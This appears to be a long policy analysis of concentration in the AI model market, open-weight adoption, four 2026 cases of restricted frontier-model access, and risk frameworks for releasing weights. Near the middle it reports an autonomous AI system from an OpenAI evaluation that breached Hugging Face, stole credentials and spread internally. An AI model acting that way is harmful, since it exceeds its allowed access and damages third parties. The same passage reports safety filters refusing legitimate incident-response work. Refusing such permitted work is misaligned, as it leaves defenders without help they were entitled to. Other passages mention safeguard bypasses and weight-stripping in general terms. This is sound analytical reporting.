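The lowest figure comes from a count of 164 models released in 2025. The count gives a model that nobody uses the same weight as one with millions of customers, and it includes many models that no lab would consider a rival to its best. It shows that many organisations can build a fairly advanced model, but not that customers have twenty equally good suppliers.

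The figure of 5,539 by country is provisional because it rests on only 23 models. For 2025, however, the counts by country and by developer use the same 164 models. Chinese organisations released 79 of them and American ones 68, which gives an index of at least 4,040 by country, compared with 490 by developer. The lower figure may reassure someone worried about a single company's hold over the market, but it is much less reassuring about a government that can give orders to every lab in its territory.

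Akimitsu concludes that models are the least concentrated part of the supply chain, and that public debate therefore focuses on the wrong part. This conclusion assumes that OpenRouter represents the whole market. Among US businesses, the concentration index for model use is well above the 1,800 threshold and higher than for cloud services. But Akimitsu is right that the index is even higher for several components of AI chips.

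### Two surveys by two investors

The estimate that three companies have 88% of US business API use comes from Tully and colleagues, who put Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. They work for Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Between November 7 and 25, 2025, Menlo surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at American companies for its annual report. It worked with a research firm that the report does not name, and presumably paid for the survey. Respondents estimated how much of their AI work each model did. Menlo then weighted the answers by the scale of each company's applications and checked them against published accounts.

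The three companies' combined 88% share alone would give an index of at least 2,580, the value if their shares were equal. Using their individual shares raises it to 2,770, and it would reach 2,914 if a single company had the remaining 12%.

Menlo found Anthropic in the lead, but Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, estimated OpenAI's share of spending on models at about 56%. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a rival investor, and disclose that it has invested in OpenAI. Each investor's survey thus put a company it had invested in first. Part of the difference may be real, because Wang and colleagues surveyed 100 executives at very large companies around the world and left out the coding start-ups that buy heavily from Anthropic. Both surveys show high concentration, and in the second, OpenAI's share alone contributes 3,136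 to the index.

The market also stayed concentrated when its leader changed. Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in late 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) already showed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. Yet the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 69% in 2023 to 77% in mid-2025 and 88% by the end of that year. Businesses could evidently leave the market leader, but most that did went to another closed lab.

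The index does not measure this mobility, which is one reason economists such as Carl Shapiro, whom Akimitsu cites, warn against inferring market power directly from concentration. It also leaves out ties between companies. Korinek and Vipra list Alphabet, Google's parent, among Anthropic's investors, but the index is calculated as if the two were entirely separate. Google does not control Anthropic, but if it did, the index for US businesses would be at least 4,450. Anthropic's actual independence from Google lies somewhere between what the two calculations assume.

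### How much people use open-weight models

Estimates of how widely people use open-weight models range from 4% to 79%, mostly because they measure different things.

Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models processed 21% of the tokens on OpenRouter between May and September 2025 but earned only 4% of the revenue. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz later put the open-weight share at 69% of the tokens he could classify as open-weight or closed. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and DeepSeek overtook Google in requests that month after Google had led for 51 weeks.

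A large share of tokens may bring in a much smaller share of revenue. If prices still differed as they did in 2025, open-weight models with 69% of the tokens would earn about 22% of the revenue.

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled less than 1% of paid model use in 2025. Its customers chose a service that makes switching between models easy, so they are probably more willing than most to try an unfamiliar one. Large companies often buy directly from the closed labs, and people who run open-weight models on their own machines don't appear in the data. The figures are good evidence of what developers do when switching is very easy.

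Among big companies, however, open-weight models lost share. Tully and colleagues found that they dropped from 19% of US business API use in 2024 to 11% in 2025, as Meta's Llama models fell behind. Chinese models had only 1%. The survey may understate open-weight use, since a company that runs Llama on its own servers has no API bill to report. It also took place eight months before Moonshot released Kimi K3, and nobody has published a comparable survey since.

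The highest figures come from Mozilla's 2026 developer survey, run with the research firm SlashData, in which 79% of developers used open-weight models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. The survey counts a developer who tries an open-weight model once a month the same as one who uses it all day, so its results don't contradict those of the other surveys. Projects built on open-weight models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production.

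| Measure | Period | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who use such models (Mozilla) | 2026 | 79% |
| OpenRouter tokens (Tunguz) | Undated | 69% |
| OpenRouter tokens (Nagle and Yue) | May to September 2025 | 21% |
| US business API use (Tully and colleagues) | November 2025 | 11% |
| OpenRouter revenue (Nagle and Yue) | May to September 2025 | 4% |

Download data covers only open-weight models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face. They counted each user at most once a day per model. For most comparisons they also excluded models more than a year old, because software often downloads old models automatically when nobody intends to use them.

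Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022 but only a marginal share by 2025. Hobbyists and online communities took over much of that share, especially after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2025 concentration began to rise again. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen had 14% of downloads of models less than a year old, and China's share (17.1%) passed the American share (15.8%).

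These download counts are weak evidence about rivals to the frontier labs. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million weights, about one seven-thousandth as many as Kimi K3, and many of the models produce images or classify text. The counts also don't measure how much each copy is used, which can range from not at all to serving a million customers.

### Why customers pay more than they seem to need to

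Nagle and Yue found that many customers paid more for models that scored worse. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a science test and a programming test at less than a tenth of the price, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Among models with similar prices and scores, customers used open-weight models 63% to 88% less than closed ones.

By one estimate, spending on OpenRouter would fall by about 70% if every customer who could switch to a better and cheaper open-weight model did so. Scaled up to the whole market, the estimated saving is $24.8 billion for 2025.

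That total is shaky. Nagle and Yue projected total spending of $35.1 billion from an estimate for the first half of the year, while Tully and colleagues later put spending on model APIs at $12.5 billion for all of 2025. The later figure excludes some spending through cloud companies, but if it is more accurate, the same percentage saving would be about $8.8 billion. The comparison also relies on public benchmarks, on which open-weight models do better than on private ones, so some customers may have had good reason to stay with closed models. Nagle also works with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, though the paper states its assumptions clearly enough for readers to test them.

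Nagle and Yue suggest that users may stay with closed models because switching takes effort, they trust a brand or they are reluctant to use foreign models. Over a third of the executives whom Wang and colleagues surveyed preferred closed models, citing their rapid improvement, a shortage of AI specialists in their own companies and, more surprisingly, data security. In Mozilla's survey, developers complained most often about the cost of hardware (27%) and about security or legal compliance (26%). Only 17% said that open-weight models did not perform well enough. Mozilla blames a lack of good tools. It has an interest in this explanation because it wants to build such tools, but that interest does not easily explain why performance ranked so low.

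All of this weakens the price cap. If switching costs a customer the equivalent of $1 per task, the leader in the earlier example can charge $4 instead of $3. The leader also gains some power to hurt the customer by refusing service, because the customer would then bear that cost.

Nagle and Yue also considered the opposite case, in which open-weight models did not exist and their users had to buy the cheapest closed model of equal quality. Spending on OpenRouter would rise by only 1% to 3.5%. But this estimate assumes that closed labs would leave their prices unchanged, so it leaves out what may be the largest benefit of open-weight models, the cap they put on closed labs' prices.

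### Open models on concentrated hardware

Openness can also move power from one group of companies to another, as David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024. In Akimitsu's summary, they showed that talk of open models obscures how concentrated the computing power and infrastructure behind those models are.

Even a free model needs chips to run, so demand for chips grows as more people use it. An early version of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Korinek and Vipra, 2023) notes that companies offering open models often make their money by supplying the computing power to run them.

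When that power is scarce, chip makers can gain at customers' expense. In the price example, if chip suppliers raise their prices until either model costs $3 per task to run instead of $1, the cap on the leader's price rises from $3 to $5. The leader still earns $2 per task, and the customer pays $2 more, which goes to the chip suppliers. A leader that makes its own chips, and still pays only $1, would earn $4. Google designs its own AI chips, and Amazon and Microsoft have been developing theirs. Competition between models therefore helps customers much less when one company controls the hardware that all the others need.

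Publishing a model's weights does not change the concentration of the AI chip supply chain. Nvidia has about 86% of the market for AI processors, according to the analysts' estimate that Akimitsu uses. Further up the supply chain, TSMC of Taiwan does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

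Cloud services are less concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 63% of the market in 2025, with an index of 1,410. But that figure covers all kinds of cloud services, and Akimitsu describes it as a substitute for data on who owns the computing capacity. Someone who rents from one of the three to run a downloaded model depends on a cloud provider instead of a lab.

The other group that may gain is a few Chinese labs. Chinese developers accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter use in July 2026. They are also less independent than they look, since Alibaba makes Qwen and has invested in Moonshot. But a large share gives an open-weight developer less power than it gives a closed one. DeepSeek, for example, cannot withdraw a model that other companies already host or raise the price they charge for it. It can still decide whether to publish its next model, and it controls what its models will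 discuss as long as nobody retrains them.

Longpre and colleagues also describe organisations that compress models or convert them to run on ordinary hardware. Three of them account for more than 22% of recent downloads. These organisations influence which models people find easy to use, but their position is easy to challenge because others can do the same work from the same weights.

### What an exit option is worth

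Customers can gain power even if nobody breaks up Nvidia. A company that depends on one closed model has to accept its developer's terms. If it can run a comparable open-weight model, it can choose among many hosts, switch when one raises its price, and keep using the model after its developer abandons it. Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for the AI features it offers travellers, according to Tully and colleagues, and the coding company Cursor built an internal model on it, both without needing a frontier lab's permission.

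The option to switch to an open-weight model benefits even customers who never use it. In the price example, the leader charges $3 only because customers could leave. At that price all of them may stay, leaving the open-weight model with no market share even though its availability keeps the price $7 below what a monopolist would charge. An open-weight model can therefore be a strong check on the leader even when few people use it. If everyone runs open-weight models on chips from one supplier, however, even heavy use can do little to change who holds power.

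A better test is whether customers could leave. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of large companies were testing or using models from at least three developers, compared with 68% less than a year earlier. Those companies could probably move some of their work at short notice. But Wang and colleagues also report that switching costs are rising. In addition, a company with three closed suppliers, all in the United States, has no protection against an order that binds all three.

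The argument that catching up spreads power is strongest for ordinary commercial work, where open-weight models are good enough and several hosts compete to serve them. It is weaker for companies without their own engineers, and it fails for tasks that only the newest closed models can do. Chip suppliers keep their power in all of these cases.

### Power that no market share records

Usage data describe purchases, but political or military power may not involve a purchase. A million tokens count the same whether students use them for homework or an intelligence service uses them to find weaknesses in a power grid. Armed forces that run models on their own networks do not appear on OpenRouter, and download counts do not distinguish a ministry that downloads a model once and runs it on thousands of processors from a single hobbyist. Market share also excludes a lab's use of its own unreleased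 model, the most exclusive form of access, because that use has no customer and no price.

A large market share does not automatically bring political power. Korinek and Vipra expect that concentration in the market for very advanced AI would give the companies in control unprecedented power over society and politics. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives companies the means and motive to seek political influence, which they can use to protect their market. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is based on measurements of how AI companies have used their market shares.

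Governments can have great power over a market in which they sell nothing. China produces about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal that some chips need in tiny quantities. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise that cost by only 0.1%. But a manufacturer that cannot get any gallium cannot make the chip. China had dominated production for years before it began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. Nobody could have told from its market share when, or against whom, it would use its position.

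## Cases in which access to frontier models was withheld or withdrawn

On at least four occasions in 2026, people lost access to leading American models or could not get it. All four cases were due to fears about the models' hacking abilities.

| Model | Who decided | Authority | Who kept access | Duration | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Its control of the weights | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | 63 days until a safeguarded public version | Competition law |
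| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, then Anthropic | Export-control law | No customers at first | 19 days for Fable 5 | Negotiation or a lawsuit |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | No binding order | About 20 companies | 12 days until government clearance | No published appeal |
| Claude Opus and Fable, for Hugging Face | Anthropic, through automatic filters | Its own usage rules | Customers with other kinds of work | During the investigation of a break-in | Complaint, or another model |

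### Anthropic picks its partners

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and gave access only to organisations it had selected, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was general-purpose, but its programming skill also made it very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, it had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. A general release would have given attackers the same ability before anyone had repaired the flaws, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have access first.

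The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model cost $125 per million output tokens, about four times what OpenAI later charged for its flagship, but Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says Anthropic looked for partners whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Although this is Anthropic's own count, it supports the security argument,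 because an attacker with the same model might have found many of these flaws first.

Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. About 200 organisations had access through the programme, roughly one in a thousand of that number.

Private companies can usually choose their customers, so an organisation that Anthropic left out had no general right to access, and its main legal recourse was competition law. Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the programme could violate the US ban on agreements that restrain trade. Google could use Mythos to repair its browser while makers of competing products could not, and the security company CrowdStrike gained an advantage over smaller firms. Once attackers had a comparable model, the excluded companies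 would be easier targets. Singh also found it unclear how Anthropic had defined critical infrastructure, since the programme did not include Meta or Oracle. One remedy would be to ask the Justice Department to review the arrangement, as medical suppliers did when they cooperated during the COVID-19 pandemic.

OpenAI used the selection to promote its own security programme, which it said would "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access". *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an essay by an adviser who helped design Meta's Oversight Board, quotes this and proposes turning Glasswing into an independent body with binding authority over every frontier lab. The essay also warns that a badly designed version could become a cartel, in which competitors need licences that the incumbents would rather not grant.

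Anthropic's criterion explains much of the pattern, even if Anthropic had no plan to favour incumbents. Software that 100 million people depend on mostly belongs to very large organisations, so a programme to protect it will mostly admit those organisations. They gain the same advantage whatever Anthropic's motive was. Google's case is also ambiguous, because Google competes with Anthropic but its parent company has invested in Anthropic.

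On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of the model with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological work. As late as June 2, it had written that nobody had yet developed strong enough safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the release followed that warning. Anthropic had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch, so the change was less sudden than it looked. American and British officials helped test the safeguards, but Anthropic alone decided when to end the restriction.

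### The directive of June 12

The US government banned exports of Fable 5 three days after the model went on sale. This was the first US export ban on an AI model and came 66 days after Glasswing began, as Wondrasek notes in *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*. The ban also covered Mythos 5, the less restricted version, which Anthropic had given only to a few Glasswing partners.

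On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was switching off both models for every customer because it had no immediate, reliable way to check nationality. Its older models stayed available.

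The government had barred only foreigners, and Anthropic extended the ban to Americans. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It certainly made the order's harmful effects clear to American customers. But the order took effect immediately, and few online services know their users' citizenship, so Anthropic's explanation is plausible too.

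The legal authority was novel. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require licences when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. However, in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that giving foreigners remote access to software is not an export if the technology itself is not transferred. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. The department had also never used a rule about hostile intelligence services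 to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

### The government's reasons and the charge of retaliation

Anthropic said Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, so the public explanation came mostly from officials' statements to the press. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models already on the market could do the same work. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The administration also accused the company of recklessness, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

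Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gives another motive, the concern that if China had access to Mythos, it might use the model against the United States or copy it by distillation. It was unclear which organisation had gained access to the model or how. This concern fits the regulation on military intelligence better than the other motives do, but it doesn't explain a ban on Canadians.

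Some observers saw the order as punishment. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred the armed forces from using its models and defence contractors from using them in government work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) pointed out that the government now treated Anthropic as too dangerous both for its own use and for foreigners.

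*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of concern for national security. It also quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition.

The timing and the lack of stated reasons make retaliation credible, but other facts count against it. The warning came from Amazon, not from one of Anthropic's opponents in government. The controls ended after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. The government also restricted OpenAI within two weeks of the order, though it had no comparable quarrel with that company. Hostility may have made officials less patient with Anthropic even if it was not their reason for acting.

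### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

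In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, assign staff to help with testing and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) presents these commitments as partly a continuation of nearly two years of joint work, so the company might have made some of them anyway. They are still the best evidence in the four cases that control over access can bring concessions.

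Customers could do little except wait or sue. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its statutory powers. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its law firm. The suit ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful, and the department could use the same reasoning again. An order that lasts less than three weeks is likely to end before most courts can rule on it.

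It is hard to tell from market totals whether the shutdown drove customers to open-weight models. The easiest substitute for Fable 5 was Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's customers could already use, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also on sale. Switching to an open-weight model would have taken more effort. Chinese models had a large share of OpenRouter's traffic in July, but Moonshot released Kimi K3 that month, so the effect of the shutdown cannot be separated from the effect of that release. A better test would measure how much work the companies that used Fable 5 before June 12 moved to Opus, to other closed models and to open-weight models, and how much they moved back to Fable in July.

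Even that test would underestimate the effects a withdrawal can have. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but users had had access for only three days, so hardly anyone can have rebuilt a business around it. The shutdown is a poor guide to what would happen if a lab withdrew a model that hospitals had relied on for a year.

Foreign users had the most reason to worry. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argued that Washington had shown it could cut off access to American models at any time without first giving its reasons. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, expected other countries to develop their own frontier models or turn to less restrictive suppliers. These are predictions by American commentators, not evidence of what any foreign government has done. A country that could not afford to train its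 own frontier model might adopt a Chinese open-weight one, but would then depend on a Chinese company instead of Washington for the next version.

### Twenty approved customers for GPT-5.6

President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, ten days before the directive. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a system for reviewing new models. They would develop classified tests of models' hacking skill, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they could choose together with officials. The order states that its section on this system does not authorise any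 mandatory licence or approval.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, all of which the government had cleared. OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It had criticised Anthropic for the kind of selection in which it was now taking part, and it said publicly that this should not become "the long-term default".

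The restriction applied to Sol, the flagship model, and to the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. If that was also true of its hacking skills, withholding Terra did little to protect the public, although officials may have wanted to check the claim. OpenAI also said that Sol was below the "critical" level in the company's safety policy. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete attack by itself. OpenAI wanted a broad launch, so it stood to benefit from this assessment.

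The government cleared GPT-5.6 for general release on July 8, twelve days after the limited launch. From June 26 until Fable 5 returned on July 1, ordinary customers could buy neither Anthropic's newest flagship nor OpenAI's, though both companies' older models remained available.

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan saw an informal licensing system with no published criteria, no appeal process and no legal recourse for a company denied approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the directive against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other lab. The Center is a progressive think tank that often opposes the administration, but a lab that had just seen a competitor lose its best product for two weeks did have good reason to agree to a request. It is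 unclear from OpenAI's agreement alone how much it acted out of fear and how much in the hope of a quicker general release.

The Center also describes how a president could abuse the arrangement. Officials could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. It gives no example of either happening. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It proposes a law that would permit temporary restrictions but require disclosure and give companies access to the courts.

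The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a lab could decline to take part in a voluntary system, or that the review could be too short to find the risks. It adds that gathering sensitive details about frontier models in federal computer systems would make those systems a target for attackers.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner, who also wrote the Center's analysis, notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models. The good reasons for keeping the hacking tests classified hardly apply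 to the rules on who can qualify for access and how to challenge a refusal.

### Hugging Face turns to GLM-5.2

In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face's computer systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, staff wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker.

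Hugging Face staff analyzing an attack first sent the material to frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. With AI analysis, they did in hours what would usually have taken days. Neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later named the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused "a large part of that work".

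Anthropic had set its filters for all customers and had not singled out Hugging Face. The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The stricter filter it added before Fable 5 returned on July 1 also blocked more routine programming work. That filter may have made the refusals more likely, but Opus refused too, and Fable's original filters might have blocked the same material.

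Hugging Face complained to the providers, but it needed answers quickly. Anthropic had a verification programme for organisations that do defensive security work, and approval in advance might have avoided the problem. A company that applies only after an attack has started may not have time to wait.

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on July 21 that the attack had come from its own models during an evaluation. These included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, while Hugging Face was defending itself with an open-weight model. Restrictions on public access did not protect Hugging Face from a lab's internal use of its models, and filters meant to stop attackers hindered Hugging Face's defence.

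Hugging Face has an interest in promoting open-weight models, but it advised only that defenders have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack, and said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Many smaller companies would lack the hardware to do this. The account is good evidence that filters can lock out a legitimate user at a critical moment, but not that GLM-5.2 was better at the analysis, since the staff could not compare it with the commercial models on the work those models refused.

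### What nobody could switch off

Hugging Face could have kept running GLM-5.2 even if Z.ai or the Chinese government had objected, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone within hours. Reddie notes that US export rules have so far left open-weight models unrestricted because nobody can practically contain them after publication.

This protection is strongest for people with their own hardware, because a government can give orders to hosting companies in its territory. A government can also ban the use or publication of open-weight models, as some in Washington proposed in 2026. Criminals who have a copy of a model get the same protection.

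The four cases cannot establish how often labs or governments cut off access. They are well known because they were unusual, and estimating a rate would also require counting the releases that went ahead without interference. The cases are also not independent, because all four happened between April and July 2026, involved American labs and reflected the same alarm about hacking. The results might be quite different under a government with different laws, or for a capability that caused less alarm.

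These cases also contain no instance of seized power. Unequal access is only the first step toward entrenched control, and the public restrictions in these cases ended within about two months. Anthropic and the government lifted them without being forced to by a court or a competitor. The Glasswing partners may have gained a lasting advantage from their head start, but Singh predicts harm to their competitors without documenting any.

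The benefits of the restrictions are just as hard to measure, because there is no record of any attacks that withholding Mythos Preview prevented. The 10,000 flaws that Anthropic's partners found are at best an indirect measure, since nobody knows how many of them an attacker would have found and used.

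## Evidence on the risks of releasing weights, and arrangements in between

The strongest objection to open weights as a remedy for concentrated power is that publishing them is permanent. A court or legislature might restrain a lab that abuses its position, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

Developers also can't monitor how people use a model once its weights are published. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after release, but people who have the weights can usually undo it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, so most attackers don't need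 the skill themselves. Some models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was given by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in offensive hacking and in biology with both medical and military uses.

Because release is permanent, a developer that is unsure about a model has a reason to wait. Suppose there is a 90% chance that publishing a model does 10 units of good and a 10% chance that it does 200 units of damage. Publishing at once has an expected value of 9 − 20, or −11. If six months of testing would show which case is true but reduce the benefit from 10 units to 9, the developer could publish only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.9 × 9, or about 8.

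Waiting to release weights helps only if it resolves the uncertainty about the risks, though, and withholding them can have permanent results too. Stead and Hobbs, for example, define extreme power concentration as entrenched. Since either choice could have irreversible results, the decision depends on how likely and how bad each outcome is.

### Marginal risk

A fraudster who writes phishing emails with a downloaded model might have written them by hand, or with ChatGPT, if nobody had published the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this observation into a test. They judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow:

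marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

If 100 frauds would succeed without the model and 103 with it, the release is responsible for three, even if the fraudsters used the model in all 103. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the test:

1. Specify who might cause the harm and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
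3. Examine the defences that exist already.
4. Gather evidence of what the release would add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons was not yet good enough to establish the marginal risk of releasing weights. Researchers who seemed to disagree had often covered different steps in assessing this risk. For example, one might show that a model can explain something dangerous while another shows that the same explanation is in any university library, and both could be right.

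The result also depends on what counts as already available. Closed models should count in part, because their safeguards are imperfect. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its testers needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The lab can also still see an attacker who gets through, and can close the account.

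Judging one release at a time can miss a gradual rise in risk. If a regulator tolerated any release that raised the yearly chance of a disaster by less than one percentage point, ten releases that each added half a point would all pass, but together they would add five points. Each released model also becomes part of the baseline against which the next is judged. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review these cumulative trends but set no limit on total risk.

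### The framework of November 2026

Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and at Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and so has a stake in how strict the rules are. They take a procedure for managing the risks of frontier models in general and remove whatever assumes that the developer still controls the model. It has six stages:

1. In risk identification, developers list how a release could cause harm through misuse or accident. For example, a company might weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally while fine-tuning it for harmless work.
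2. In setting thresholds, they decide how much risk is unacceptable.
3. In risk analysis, they test the worst that a well-equipped attacker could get out of the weights, and compare it with existing tools and closed models to estimate the marginal risk.
4. In risk evaluation, they put the model in a green, yellow or red zone. They publish a green model, restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and suspend the release of a red one.
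5. In risk mitigation, they concentrate on measures that still work after release, above all filtering dangerous material out of the training data.
6. In risk governance, they share duties with the sites that host the model and the companies that adapt it, since the developer no longer deals with users.

A release crosses the threshold when the danger it creates outweighs society's ability to withstand and recover from harm (its resilience). The danger depends on where people will use the model, who might abuse it, and what it can do once somebody has removed its safeguards. Comparing danger with resilience takes judgement because the factors have no common unit. Resilience also varies by country, but people can download the model anywhere, so a developer that took the rule literally would have to plan for the least prepared society.

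Under the framework, marginal risk determines how much checking a release needs. A model that surpasses the best closed ones needs the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model level with them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only light measures. This scale is weak because the best closed models keep improving. An open-weight model in 2027 could have skills that alarmed governments in 2026 and still rank well below the best closed models of its day. The framework also sets fixed "red lines" for hacking, biology and other dangers, which should catch such a model if developers apply them before making the comparison.

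Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control and systemic risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes either worse. They list the diffusion of power as one of the benefits of openness. They do not settle some questions of responsibility, including who is liable when someone modifies a published model to do harm.

### Hacking and the date of an open equivalent

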